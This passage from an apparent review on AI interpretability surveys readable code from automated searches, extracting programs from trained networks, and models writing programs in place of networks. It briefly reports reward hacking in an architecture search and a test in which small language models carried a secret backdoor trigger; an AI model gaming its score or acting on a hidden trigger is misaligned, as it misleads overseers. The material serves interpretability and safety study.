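| C | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

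The last two terms of the formula are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the function avoids machine A, where the job would take half the cores but hardly any of the memory. The first two terms favour machines with more room, so the function chooses C over B.

Novikov and colleagues say Google chose this code over a deep reinforcement-learning approach, in which a trained network would have done the scoring. They say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures comparing the two in their account of the scheduler, so the performance claim rests on the company's word.

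The claims about readability are easier to check, because the function is in the paper. It can be interpreted, as the table shows, and a reader can catch its flaws. It divides by zero if a job requests no memory or no processor time, so Google must either handle such jobs separately or never send them to this function. The original code also calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which is misleading because a residual is usually what is left over. The function's predictability is more limited. An engineer can calculate any single score in advance, but nobody could tell from the formula how much capacity it would save across all of Google's machines, so the company needed a simulator and historical data to estimate that. After deployment, Google measured an average saving of 0.7% of its computing resources, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the function had been in use for over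 a year.

A bad score also does limited damage. It could waste capacity, but Borg has already checked that every machine on the list can run the job.

AlphaEvolve's longer programs are harder to judge. In one project, it rewrote a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 rounds of mutation, the program gained several sources of random noise, a penalty for large values and 11 new settings. Comments explain most of the additions, so a programmer could follow each one, but it would be much harder to tell which ones are necessary. Lion's designers tested this by deleting statements from their program. In AlphaEvolve, the score doesn't reward removing code that has stopped helping unless the user includes simplicity in it.

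Some of the code that automated searches improve is in a language people don't normally read. For example, AlphaEvolve improved compiler-generated instructions in a format that developers use for debugging but don't usually edit. It made one important operation 32% faster, and human experts then had to confirm that the new version was correct for all inputs.

Anyone can see what the scheduler function does and make a fair guess at why it helps, so a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge goes too far when it describes "absolute opacity about what works and why" in AlphaEvolve. That description is more accurate for the matrix program, although anyone can still remove one ingredient at a time from the code and run it again. That would be harder to do with a reinforcement-learning rule stored in weights.

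### Searches for new architectures

Architecture searches look for better ways to connect the parts of a network. In 2017 researchers at Google searched for a small "cell", a pattern of operations that the network repeats many times. The winning design, NASNet, combined filters of several widths, averaging steps and direct connections in an irregular pattern. A diagram of the cell showed exactly which operation fed into which, but did little to explain why this arrangement did better than similar ones.

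A search can reward more than accuracy. Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*, looked for networks that predict where proteins attach to DNA or RNA. Biologists already know many of the short patterns, called motifs, that particular proteins recognise. The researchers' search method, BioNAS, scored each architecture by

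*R* = −(*L* + λ*K*)

where *L* is the trained network's loss on data held back from training, and *K* measures how far the patterns in its first layer are from the known motifs. The weight λ sets how much the agreement with biologists' knowledge counts.

To test the effect of λ, the researchers trained each of 216 small architectures 20 times on simulated DNA, then ran the search 100 times for each of seven values of λ. Values between 0.1 and 1 produced networks that predicted well and had recognisable motifs in their first layer. With smaller values the networks still predicted well but their motifs were less recognisable, and with larger values the networks were less accurate. Filter width partly explains this. The search for accuracy alone tended to select filters that covered 14 DNA letters, while the search for recognisable motifs tended to select filters that covered 20, probably because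 a wider filter is more likely to hold a whole motif.

The researchers tested whether such a score would merely reward networks for repeating what biologists already know. They simulated data with three motifs and gave the search only two of them. The networks it chose showed the third motif more clearly than other equally accurate networks did. Since accuracy alone didn't settle which network was best, a second term in the score could pick a more readable one without losing much accuracy. However, *K* measures readability only in the first layer, and it needs experts who can describe some of the right patterns in advance.

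More recent searches use language models. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of cooperating AI agents. One agent, the Researcher, reads summaries of earlier architectures, then writes down the motivation for a new one and implements it in the same pass. Other components train the design, analyze the results and store them for the next round. ASI-Arch therefore records a reason for every architecture, which NASNet did not. But the Researcher writes that reason before the design is tested, so a design that scores well may do so for a different reason.

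The scores also deserve some doubt. The ASI-Arch paper, originally titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" (the title cited in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026), reported 106 state-of-the-art architectures from 1,773 experiments. Training results vary by chance, so a search that keeps the best of 1,773 will include some that scored well by luck. ASI-Arch's verification stage should remove some of these. According to the paper, its measure of quality is also vulnerable to reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. In addition, a design that performs best in a small model may lose its lead in a large one. In Chen and colleagues' search for Lion, some programs kept improving on the small test tasks while doing worse on a task about 500 times larger. Overconfident claims about such designs matter for interpretability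 because people can waste effort explaining an advantage that doesn't exist.

### Asking for simplicity

When a language model does the searching, people can ask in plain words for readable designs. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an open-source project from 2026, a coding agent edits a short training script, runs it for a few minutes and keeps the change if the model's loss falls. Karpathy instructs the agent to prefer simpler code when results are equal, and to weigh a small gain against the complexity it adds. This resembles the λ in BioNAS, except that the agent has to judge for itself how much complexity a gain justifies.

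AlphaEvolve offers a similar option. Novikov and colleagues explain that a user can have a separate language model grade each program for a quality such as simplicity, then use the grade as an extra score or as a reason to discard the program. A system can also measure simplicity without favoring it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and complexity as measures that help keep the population of programs varied, and this use can keep long programs in the population as well as short ones.

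It is unclear how much such requests achieve. Getting an evaluator to reward the right thing is hard, even when readability isn't a goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. Users who also wanted readable solutions would have to work out how to score readability. Beyer (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, does advertise AlphaEvolve to customers as returning "human-readable, optimized code".

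Other agents also write code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own. A search can therefore produce learning rules and research code that people can read if it works in a language they know and someone values simplicity.

The weights remain hard to understand even when the learning method is readable. Lion's formula specifies exactly how to adjust each of the 305 million weights in one of Chen and colleagues' vision models, but like ordinary gradient descent, it doesn't explain what any of them is for. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix calculation, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% but didn't make their weights any easier to understand.

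## Extracting a readable program from a trained network

A trained network stores what it has learned in weights, however readable its learning rule is. Program extraction tries to turn those weights into an explicit program that behaves the same way on a stated set of inputs. If this worked for large models, the opacity of a newly trained successor system would matter much less, because people could read the extracted program and perhaps run it in place of the network.

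### Whether a program would lose anything

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that neural networks are powerful because they can learn, not because they are especially good at executing what they have learned. Gradient descent can follow the slope of the loss to a good set of weights. Python programs have no such slope, so finding a good one requires searching through an exponentially large number of candidates.

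That advantage no longer matters once training ends. The finished network is one kind of parallel calculation, and ordinary software can run in parallel too. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with verified software that does the same thing. They suggest the software might even be more efficient, since networks do worse than older methods on some basic tasks, such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions.

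A trained network can be printed out as source code without losing anything, but the resulting program explains nothing. The proposal requires a program short and orderly enough for people to read or for machines to prove things about, and the distinction between learning and executing doesn't show that one exists.

If a network has learned a million unrelated facts, any program that gives the same answers has to store those facts. It could keep them in a database where a reader could look up each entry, but it couldn't be short. Addition, by contrast, needs only a short program. The program for recognising a cat is presumably somewhere in between, and only experiments can show how long it has to be.

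Even when a short program exists, someone has to find it, and the difficulty of that search is what made networks attractive in the first place. A trained network helps because it is a working solution and researchers can inspect every number in it. Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to use it. A capable model could write what it has learned as code, as a physicist writes down how objects fall, or a second AI could work out the program from the first one's weights. They worried that the first method might require human-level AI, which could come too late to help with safety. Most work on extraction has started from the weights.

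### From a small network to Python

An early automated attempt was MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested on simple tasks with lists of numbers. Tegmark was one of the researchers. MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a small vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

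*y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the current item, *h*ᵢ the hidden state and *y*ᵢ the output. The functions *f* and *g* are small neural networks, and the aim is to replace both with formulas. MIPS does this in five steps:

1. It trains networks of many sizes and keeps the smallest one it finds that gets every test example right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the behaviour unchanged.
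3. It records the hidden states on many examples and looks for clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers.
4. It tabulates how *f* and *g* act on those bits or numbers, and searches for the simplest formulas that fit.
5. It puts the formulas into a Python loop and prints the program.

The second step works because many different sets of weights give the same behaviour. For example, stretching or rotating the hidden state doesn't affect the output if the weights that read it undo the change. MIPS uses this freedom to remove unnecessary connections, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list was hard to recognise at a glance. Its five variables started at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, with updates such as "−b + c + 190". With the step included, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the program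 adds them up.

In the third step, MIPS has to recognise whole numbers that have been scaled and shifted. If a hidden state with one component takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. The values are therefore 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, so they probably represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Binary addition shows the whole process. The network reads two binary numbers column by column, starting with the units. When the researchers plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states, the points fell into four tight clusters. Four is the number of combinations of two bits, so MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11 and kept the one that led to the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry. There are also four possible pairs of input digits, so the network's behaviour amounts to a table with 16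 rows. MIPS reduced this to two formulas, given here with clearer variable names:

```
output = carry XOR c XOR d
carry  = (carry + c + d > 1)
```

The digits in the current column are *c* and *d*, and both formulas use the carry from the column before. Adding 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01) goes like this:

| Column | *c* | *d* | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
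| 2s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output is binary 100, or 4. This is the ripple adder, the principle that Miller's group also found in their evolved circuits. Michaud and colleagues also wrote a machine-checkable proof that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. Language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that extraction can recover algorithms that a language model of the time could not write from examples.

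MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, although a person would use the same carrying rule in all of them. In some failed tasks, the hidden states were too noisy or distorted, which put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous quantities, so there were no clean clusters to find. The score of 32 out of 62 also leaves out tasks that the networks did not learn perfectly. The remaining tasks were simple, and MIPS had chosen the networks partly because they were small.

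### Decompiling small transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains many attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and combines information from them in those proportions. The layers of attention heads alternate with MLP layers, small networks that process each token separately.

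RASP is a programming language for describing what transformers compute. Its main operations match the transformer architecture. "Select" chooses which positions to look at, "aggregate" combines what is there, and other operations transform each position by itself. Researchers could already compile RASP programs into transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, decompiling transformers trained in the ordinary way into RASP programs.

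They first translate the transformer into their own dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if a rescaling step called layer normalisation can be replaced by a simpler linear one. The resulting program is enormous because it needs a separate variable for every path information can take through the heads. The researchers then remove parts of the program that make little difference to the output, and replace the remaining tables of numbers with named operations, such as "choose the previous position", wherever these work just as well. They count the result as a success if its predictions match the original model's on at least 90% of inputs.

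For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count how often each character appears and choose the most frequent.

A program for copying a string is almost as simple. Suppose the string is D B C A, with no repeated letters, and the model has so far written D B. One operation has labelled each position in the string with the letter before it. A second operation finds the position labelled B, which contains C, and outputs C. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here the software produced it as a program automatically.

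Another program checks whether brackets nest correctly, up to four deep, using a method that is unusual but not hard to follow. A person would probably keep a running count of open brackets. The transformer instead calculates what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, what share are closing brackets, and what share is the marker at the start of the text. There is only one start marker, so its share is that of a single symbol. Another opening bracket is allowed as long as the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing ones by less than four times the start marker's share.

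Line counts make these programs look more explicit than they are, though. The bracket program has four lines, but one of them is a learned function that the researchers couldn't replace with a named operation. They worked out what it does by feeding it sample inputs and looking at the outputs. The 90% threshold also means an extracted program may disagree with its network on up to one input in ten. That might be good enough for a rough explanation, but a developer who wanted to replace the network would need to know what happens on those inputs.

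Whether decompilation succeeded depended mostly on what the network had learned. Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least some models still worked at the greater lengths, and the researchers could extract programs from those models but not from the models that failed. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, decompilation succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages on which models worked on longer inputs, and for none of the 3 on which they did not.

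This pattern is partly due to how the researchers measured success. They compared program and network at lengths up to 150, so a program for a network that fails on long inputs would have to reproduce its mistakes. When they compared only at the training lengths, they could extract programs from some of these networks but not others. Some networks seem to get the right answers through a complicated set of special cases that no short program in this language can express. Better extraction tools would not solve that problem, but training the network differently might. *Weights to Code* (2026) goes further and changes the transformer itself, so that its internal values are discrete and easier to turn into Python.

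The networks in these experiments had at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be converted into a simple RASP program, because its training data contain so much grammar and world knowledge. They find it more plausible that language models contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks.

### A checked circuit in a larger model

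In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) looked for sub-programs of this kind in a model about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One task was to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one, and the other was to choose a square or curly closing bracket. For each task, he wanted to find a circuit, meaning a small set of the model's parts and connections that gives the right answer when everything else is set to zero. He then wanted to check it with a solver, a program that either finds an input that breaks a claim or proves that no such input exists within stated limits.

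Finding exact circuits was difficult. A bracket circuit that was correct on all 256 prompts used to select it was correct on only 247 of 256 new ones. Somani added those new prompts to his selection data and tried again, and the next circuit scored 255 on another new set of 256. A third circuit was correct on all 512 new prompts, but only by keeping 340 connections and all 144 of the model's attention heads. A quotation-mark circuit with just 17 connections scored 511 out of 512.

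The two tasks need almost the same algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and matches its type. The difference therefore seems to come from how training happened to spread each behaviour through the model. Even when two behaviours would each take one line of Python, one can be compact in the network and the other scattered across it, so nobody can tell from a task alone how easy it will be to extract.

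A second obstacle was that the solver could not handle the formulas for ordinary attention. An attention head multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input, and in a model of this size each vector is hundreds of numbers long. Somani therefore replaced two attention heads in the quotation-mark circuit with short programs that select which tokens to attend to based on the tokens' identities and positions.

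Somani then retrained the model to restore its accuracy, and it learned to do the task without the programs. Removing both of them from the retrained model didn't change its decisions. Much the same thing had happened in a tiny model with about 8,000 parameters. In the larger model, before he installed any programs, removing the two original heads still left it right on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. The model could therefore already handle most prompts without those heads, and retraining only extended this ability to the remaining 24.

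In the end he froze everything except the weights that pass on the programs' results, so training could not strengthen any other route. The final circuit needed only one of the two programs and had three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the program, and from the program to the output. The solver confirmed that the circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts and that small changes to the numbers feeding the final choice would not alter the answer. The whole check took just over a minute. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 24.67 to 25.57.

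Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The circuits he found in the trained model were either slightly wrong or too large and complicated to check, so he had to change the model until it contained one he could check. The proof applies only to the circuit he built and the prompts on the list. It doesn't show that the original model chose quotation marks in this way. The solver also found one very short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

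The finished model still has its other route. Removing both programs changes the outcome on only 24 of the 1,280 prompts. A reader who fully understood the three-connection circuit would know one sufficient way for the model to choose a quotation mark, but not what the rest of the model was doing when it made the same choice. That is a serious gap for someone worried about hidden behaviour in a successor system.

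Another of Somani's experiments shows why a solver is worth using. His candidate program for tracking quotation marks agreed with a circuit on every example in the data, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which they differed.

### Larger extractions

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) reports the largest extraction by model size. It covers attention heads in four models, the largest of which, Llama-3B, has about three billion parameters. For each head, the researchers gave a language model a summary of where the head attended in sample sentences and asked for a Python function that would predict this from the text alone. This produced a library of 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150 in fees.

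They scored each program by how much its predictions overlapped with the real attention weights. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two words and the program predicts 1 and 0. Adding the smaller value for each word gives 0.8, and adding the larger gives 1.2, so the score is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or about 67%. The programs for many heads scored higher, but a substantial fraction scored below 60%.

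The researchers then replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by 16% at best. On multiple-choice questions, they could replace 30–40% of heads without much loss. These figures may overstate how much of a language model the programs capture, because many of the best-matched heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, a pattern that is easy to describe and often contributes little. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting the best-matched heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did, until about a quarter were gone.

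For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best match was a program written for another head, so much of the library seems to consist of generic patterns that roughly fit many heads. The programs also describe only where a head attends. The information it picks up there, and everything the MLP layers do with that information, is still only in the weights.

*SymTorch* (2026) addresses some of that remainder by fitting mathematical formulas to MLP layers. Replacing one to seven layers of a language model let it process text 2–19% faster, which is some evidence that extracted programs could be efficient. The models with formulas did better than models that skipped those layers, but that is much easier than matching the original model and doesn't show that performance was preserved.

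Researchers might not need to extract programs from the largest models. If a small network solves a task in the same way as a large one, an explanation of the small one would also apply to the large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test of whether two networks solve a task in the same way, based on how similar their internal representations are. They tried it on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The test indicated that Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used the same method and that GPT-2 models used a different one, in line with what other researchers had found by studying the models directly. But to use the test, researchers must already know which components matter for the task, and finding them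 is often the hard part.

Their work also illustrates how a program can replace a network without explaining it. To check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, a network could sort the list or look for duplicates. A program that sorts could replace a network that looks for duplicates, but it would be a wrong account of how that network works. Comparing their outputs on the same inputs would not reveal the error, because both methods give the same answers.

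Models with three billion parameters are far smaller than the leading models, and the extractions at that size were partial. The exact results cover only very small networks or very narrow decisions, such as Somani's circuit, which chooses between two tokens out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Nobody has extracted a program for everything that even a small language model does.

### Frontier models as decompilers

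AI models have also begun to do the extraction. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. The models could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Within about six minutes, each had written a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs showed that the network works out where the ball will land, moves the paddle there, and ignores the bricks.

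This is much faster than earlier extractions, but Astra had written that network's weights directly instead of training them with an optimiser. It had designed a strategy and encoded it in a network with only 815 non-zero weights, so recovering the program meant reversing that encoding. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, and most of them are small.

Trained networks proved harder to read, though the tests differed. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole and asked Astra to describe what the network did from its weights alone, without any tools. Astra identified the game and the positions of all nine holes, but it thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it and missed that whacking is a separate action. The researchers also trained pairs of small language models, with one model in each pair trained to produce gibberish after a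 secret trigger. When the poisoned data had been mixed in throughout training, Astra picked out the altered model in all ten attempts, but it never found the trigger or described the behaviour.

The same study includes a task closer to recognising a cat. Astra wrote networks to classify handwritten digits without seeing any of the images, and they were right about 50% of the time. A simple program that compares each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82%, and an ordinary trained network the same size as Astra's scored 96.7%. The simple program is easy to understand because it consists of ten blurry pictures and a rule for choosing the nearest. The trained network gets about 15 more digits in every hundred right, and it is not yet clear how many of those a readable program could also get right.

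## Having a capable model write the program instead of running the network

Researchers can also ask a model to write a program for a task it can do, instead of trying to interpret its weights. For example, a model that plays a game well may be able to write a program that plays it too, which people can then test. The program might not explain how the network plays, but that matters less if people run the program instead of the network.

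In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that developers use their most powerful networks only to learn new algorithms, then deploy verified code written by the networks instead of the networks themselves. He points out that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into Python. He conjectures that the fraction a neural network can turn into code also grows with its intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at it.

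### How to test the conjecture

Tegmark doesn't say how to measure this fraction. One way would be to score a model twice on each of a wide range of tasks, once doing the task itself and once using a program it has written to do it. Dividing the program's score by the model's own score gives the share of the skill that the model has exported. If the conjecture is right, the average share will rise from one generation of models to the next.

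The conjecture could fail even while the programs improved. Suppose a model labels 60% of a set of photographs correctly and its program labels 30%. If the next model scores 90% and its program 36%, the program has improved, but the exported share has fallen from a half to two-fifths. The same pattern across many tasks would refute the conjecture. The comparison between cats and people is weak evidence, because people also have skills they can't explain. For example, most native speakers follow grammar rules they couldn't state.

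A fair test would have to prevent the program from calling the model or containing a trained network. It would also have to prevent the model from learning much about the task while writing the program, or the program would partly contain new knowledge instead of knowledge the model already had. The experiments of 2026 come closer to meeting the first requirement than the second.

### Programs that play games

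In a chess competition between AI models, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Flash write code to check its moves, which prevented all illegal moves in tests on 145 text games. They then had Flash write code that plays 16 one-player games on its own, so no language model runs during play.

Flash wrote each player in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's, revising earlier versions based on their errors and rewards in the game. A version scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the game's reward, between 0 and 1. The loop took about 89 rounds per game on average.

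The finished programs averaged 0.870, against 0.844 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Game by game the programs did less well. They won three games, lost five and tied eight. These are the eight games without a tie:

| Game | Flash playing directly | GPT-5.2, high effort | Program written by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.745 | 0.912 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.107 | 0.183 | 0.597 |
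| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 | 0.410 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Secretary | 0.550 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Sokoban | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.850 |
| Average of all 16 games | 0.673 | 0.844 | 0.870 |

The programs' lead depends on Peg Jump. Without that game, GPT-5.2 would lead 0.872 to 0.861. To save money, the researchers also ran GPT-5.2 at high effort only five times per game, compared with 20 times for the programs.

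Flash's programs did at least as well as Flash itself in all 16 games, so by the measure above it exported more than 100% of its skill. This is probably because Flash learned from the game's feedback while writing the programs, which it could not do when playing directly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write a program that plays better than the model does, but it doesn't test Tegmark's conjecture.

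Two-player games are much harder for this method. A good player has to anticipate what the opponent will do, which often means looking ahead during the game. A program can look ahead only if it also contains a model of how the game works. Lou and colleagues therefore tried complete programs only on one-player games.

The Minesweeper program shows how readable the results can be. It is several pages long, but it has plenty of comments and a clear plan. It opens near the centre of the board, then looks for squares that must be safe, and guesses only when it finds none. One of its rules compares pairs of clues. If one clue requires one mine among squares A and B, and another requires one among A, B and C, then C must be safe.

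A reader can also find the program's weak points. It assumes that a board of any size has ten mines, which a programmer could correct in a minute. When it has to guess, it estimates a square's risk separately from each neighbouring clue and averages the results. An exact calculation would count the arrangements of mines that fit all the clues together.

### Controllers for fluids and robots

Engineers often train neural networks to control moving fluids, for example to reduce the drag on a cylinder or smooth the waves on a falling film of liquid. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, asked coding agents to write controllers for 13 simulated problems of this kind. Each agent had the same amount of simulation as the reinforcement learning used to train the competing networks. The best agent-written controllers beat the best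 trained network on eight problems, matched it on two and did worse on three.

The controller for the falling film is a good example. Each of its five jets has sensors upstream, and the program combines four features of their readings into one number:

*s* = *m* − 0.58*r* + 0.92*c* − 0.23*l*

Here *m* is the average flow above its normal level, *r* is the difference between the two ends of the sensed stretch, *c* measures how far the middle rises above the ends, and *l* is the excess at the last sensor. The jet then acts against the value of *s* from 11 steps earlier. The agent included this delay without being told to, and it makes sense because a wave takes time to travel from the sensors to where the jet can affect it.

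Garnier and colleagues warn against giving the exact coefficients a physical meaning. A reader can see why the formula has a delay and a term for the wave's shape, but not why that term's coefficient is 0.92. Even so, the formula was easy to adapt. To go from five jets to ten, the agent kept its structure and changed a handful of numbers, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8.

The published controllers are each 6 to 16 lines of pseudocode, but some of them explain very little. One is a fixed schedule of 18 numbers that doesn't use the sensors. Another multiplies every sensor reading by a fitted weight and adds up the results, so it is a small linear model written as code.

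The agents also followed rules that favoured readable code. Garnier and colleagues banned neural networks and had the agents remove branches that didn't help. The study therefore shows that readable controllers can compete with networks on these problems, but not that an agent would choose to write readable ones.

More data did not always help. For one cylinder problem, the researchers gave an agent measurements from the whole simulated flow, and its best controller scored −0.33. An earlier controller that used only the ordinary sensors had scored −0.12 (higher is better). People usually train a network to find what matters in so many measurements. But a short program can use a lot of data if the same rule applies everywhere. In a turbulent channel, the agent's controller reads a grid of measurements on each wall and applies one local formula at every point. It cut drag by nearly 40%, compared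 with about 30% for the best trained network.

A study of robot planning gives some evidence about how a designer's ability affects its code. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs for 28 simulated environments, then froze each program and tested it on 100 new cases. Programs by GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 86%, compared with 74% for programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's code also tended to be more compact. It often used a few fixed arm positions or a direct formula, while Opus's code more often searched through large sets of candidate movements and had fallbacks for when they failed. Among programs that solved every test case, Astra's took 1.3 milliseconds to choose an action and Opus's took 11.7.

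This counts a little against the expectation that stronger designers will write stranger code, although two models from different companies are too few to show a trend. Compact code can also be wrong. In a task where the robot sorts cubes into bins, Astra's programs assigned the cubes by their order in the data, which worked with four cubes and failed every time with twenty. A reader who knew the task would have reason to question that rule before running the larger test.

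All these robot programs received the position and shape of every object as numbers, so they did not have to recognise anything in a camera image. Image recognition would probably be the hardest task for a readable program.

### World models written as code

A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. It is usually a trained network, but *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a language model that writes a world model in Python from a game's written rules and some sample play. A standard search algorithm then uses this code to play out many possible continuations and choose a move. This avoids many of the illegal moves and shallow strategies that occur when a language model chooses moves directly.

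Programs of this kind are made of functions that each do a simple job. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), one function lists the legal moves, another returns the position after a move, and another gives the final rewards. A person who knows the game can compare each function with the rulebook. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes it as an advantage that people can inspect, replay and check such code separately from the model that wrote it. Predicting the player's next move is much harder, because the move depends on more simulated games than a person could calculate by hand.

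Tests can also give too much confidence in a world model. Developers typically test whether it predicts what happens in random play, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a model can pass this test and still play badly. The code could lack a rule that strong players rely on and still score well on accuracy if that rule seldom comes up in random games. Reading the code would be a useful second check, since a missing rule is easy to notice with the rulebook at hand.

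In worlds that people see, a network still does some of the work. In *Code World Model*, Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) describe a prototype in which a coding agent writes the state and rules of a game world and a video model draws it. Code determines whether an attack hits by comparing the attacker's range with the distance to the target, while the video model's weights determine how the attack looks. They chose this split partly because building detailed shapes, materials and animation explicitly takes a lot of work.

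### Putting known rules into weights

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) asked models to do the opposite and turn a program into a network. He gave nine language models the source code of 20 unpublished puzzle games and had them either write a Python player or set the weights of a small network without training it. On new levels, the Python players written by the four strongest models solved 97–100% of the cases, while the same models' networks solved 33–56%.

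The networks improved to 68–90% when the models could also design the architecture, but they were programs in another format. About 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks encoded logic directly, for example by multiplying two values to represent AND. Whenever a model's first attempt at writing weights solved at least half the cases of a game, its first Python player for that game did too. Lehmann suggests that the models first work out a program and then translate it into weights.

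An AI designer that already has a working program would gain little by hiding it in a network, at least for tasks like those in Lehmann's tests. Training might improve a program once it is in weights, but in those tests the first round of ordinary reinforcement learning destroyed most of what the written weights could do. The networks that the models designed for themselves were also slower than the Python players.

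The study also gives some support to Tegmark's conjecture, because newer models wrote better programs. On the first attempt, Python players written by GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86% of the cases, and those by GPT-6.1 Sol solved 96%. Those by Claude Opus improved from 72% with version 5 to 85% with version 5.5. However, the margins of error overlap, and Lehmann did not measure how well the models play the games themselves, so nobody can calculate what share of their playing ability they put into the programs. The models were also given the rules, and turning rules into code is a different skill from writing down what a network has learned from millions of examples.

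Lehmann notes that the games suit programs because each game's code specifies exactly what appears on the screen, and he proposes natural images as a harder test. The Turing Institute study used handwritten digits, which are closer to natural images, and Astra's written network did far worse on them than a trained one.

### How long the whole program would be

Each of these programs does one narrow job. Knowing how much a network can store helps in estimating the size of a program that held everything in a large language model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. As they added data, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter.

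For a model with a trillion parameters, this gives

10¹² × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10¹² bits = 450 gigabytes

If a line of code has 40 characters and each character takes 8 bits, a line takes 320 bits, so 450 gigabytes would hold about 11 billion lines. Someone reading a line every second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need nearly 1,600 years to finish.

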